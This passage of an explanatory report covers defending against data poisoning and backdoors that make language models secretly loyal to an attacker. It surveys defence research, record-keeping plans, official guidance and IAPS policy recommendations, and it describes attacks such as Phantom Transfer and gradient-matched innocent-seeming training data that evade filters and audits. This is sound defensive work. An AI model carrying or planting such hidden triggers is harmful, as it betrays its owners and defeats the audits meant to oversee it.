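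Researchers don't yet know whether an owner can remove a loyalty without knowing its trigger. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, suggests that defenders plant and remove backdoors of their own. Bouger and colleagues suggest the same, but their experiments gave mixed results. The note also suggests planting several passwords along with a "master password" that overrides them, then including the master password in every prompt in the hope that it overrides the attacker's password too.

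Forethought thinks that an owner's chances depend heavily on the records they kept, and compares three levels of security:

| Precaution | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit the trained model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stop anyone swapping in a different model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keep a tamper-proof record of all training data | Yes | No | No |

Under Plan A, the company can filter the data before training and use the saved copy to guide its audits afterwards. Under Plan B, the auditors have only the model, and an attacker may have used any password. The note's author expects Plan B to be inadequate in the end. In January 2026, he suspected that the leading companies were still at Plan C. He would still put about 55% of new research effort into Plan B and about 40% into Plan A, because companies may not have complete records in time.

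A complete record is useful only if someone can recognise the poison in it. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. Forethought describes another possible attack, similar to forging, in which an attacker makes a secretly loyal copy of a half-trained model, then looks for innocent-seeming data whose gradients push the original towards the copy. An accurate log would list those data, but an auditor might see nothing wrong with them. Forethought therefore suggests extra caution with any data generated partway through training.

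### What official guidance asks for

Much of the official advice is about preventing poisoning. In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners issued an information sheet on AI data security. Its steps against poisoning include verifying where data come from and running quality controls, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. Those steps would help an owner trace poisoned records, but they wouldn't show that a repaired model is safe. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for secure and resilient systems in national security and for agencies to share information about threats. NIST's 2025 taxonomy catalogues attacks and defences but doesn't set a standard of proof for an owner whose model has been attacked.

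Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argue that AI integrity lacks a framework that defines levels of security and gives concrete advice. They want developers to combine secure infrastructure, training-data records, model audits and monitoring during use, which may catch a backdoor that the audits missed. They also recommend signing checkpoints at each stage of development so that a company can show that it deployed the model it audited.

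Their report makes four recommendations to the US government:

- Organise exercises in which intelligence agencies test developers' security and private specialists try to poison leading models.
- Have NIST write voluntary security frameworks that cover a model's whole development.
- Set up a centre through which developers and security agencies can share information about threats.
- Fund research programmes on detecting compromised models, securing infrastructure and controlling AI systems in use.

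The poisoning exercises would measure how often auditors miss a backdoor that someone has tried hard to hide, which an owner's own tests can't do. But a useful estimate would take many exercises. Even if auditors found all of 20 planted backdoors, their true miss rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. A real attacker might also be better at hiding backdoors than the specialists.
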